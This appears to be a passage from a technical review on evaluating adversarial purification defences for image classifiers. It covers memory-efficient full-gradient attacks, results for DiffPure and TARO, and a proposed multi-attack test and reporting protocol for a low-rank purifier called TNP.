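Computing exact gradients through a long purification used to take too much memory, because the software had to keep a record of every step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* describes how checkpointing avoids this. The attack stores only the image after each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time to obtain its derivative. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.69%. An attack on TNP could store the cores after each adjustment in the same way, but it would still take a long time to run, because checkpointing saves only memory.

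Stronger attacks do not always lower the score. Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, optimises each image using a diffusion model at several noise levels. Its basic version scored 88.27% under PGD with a simplified gradient, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation. A version with an additional model of adversarial perturbations scored 86.91% and 87.50% respectively. The AutoAttack test used only 128 images, so its standard error is three to four points, but the second version shows no sign of a large drop. Optimising each image can therefore be compatible with high robustness, at least with the help of trained models, but whether it can work without them is untested.

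### A test for model-free purifiers

A convincing test would combine several attacks, because each can fail for a different reason. For a purifier such as TNP, it should include the following:

1. **A proper transfer attack.** Compute perturbations on the classifier alone and keep the strongest one for every image, including those that fail. Repeat this with a cheaper purifier in front of the classifier, such as a plain quantized tensor train.
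2. **An attack through the whole purifier.** Use exact gradients, including second derivatives, wherever possible. Where a step has no useful gradient, try several stand-ins.
3. **An attack that needs no gradients.** RayS or Square Attack can reveal a defence that only hides its gradients.
4. **Attacks aimed at the purifier's assumptions.** For a low-rank method, these should include smooth perturbations, repeated tiles and patterns that share rows or columns with the image, all within the same epsilon.
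5. **A fair treatment of randomness.** Measure how often the answer changes when the same image goes through twice. Run the attack with a fixed random seed that the attacker knows, as well as with new random choices, and report both single answers and majority votes.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) is a useful example of how to report robustness because it lists attacks on the classifier alone separately from attacks by someone who knows the purifier and its random seed.

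Some simple checks can show whether an attack is working. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as an oblivious one, and running it for longer should change little. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) continued its attack to 180 steps on 20 web pages. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the original attack had been too short for the second. The same paper raised the perturbation limit as far as 128/255 to look for hidden gradients. At that limit, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so an attack is faulty if an image classifier still does better than guessing.

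The final score should count an image as correct only if the purifier and classifier together label it correctly under every attack. To pass, this combination must score higher than the classifier alone does on the same images under the strongest attack available, by more than chance could explain. The results should also include the accuracy lost on clean images when the purifier is added.

A first version of this test on TNP could use shorter fits to avoid months of computation. If a fit with a tenth of the iterations took a tenth of the time, 200 steps with 20 samples on 100 images would take about six days on one graphics processor, plus the time to compute gradients. The resulting perturbed images would then go through the full purifier. With 100 images, the standard error would be about five percentage points. That is too large to confirm a five-point gain over a robust classifier,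 but small enough to show whether TNP's accuracy with an ordinary classifier stays near 55% or falls towards zero.
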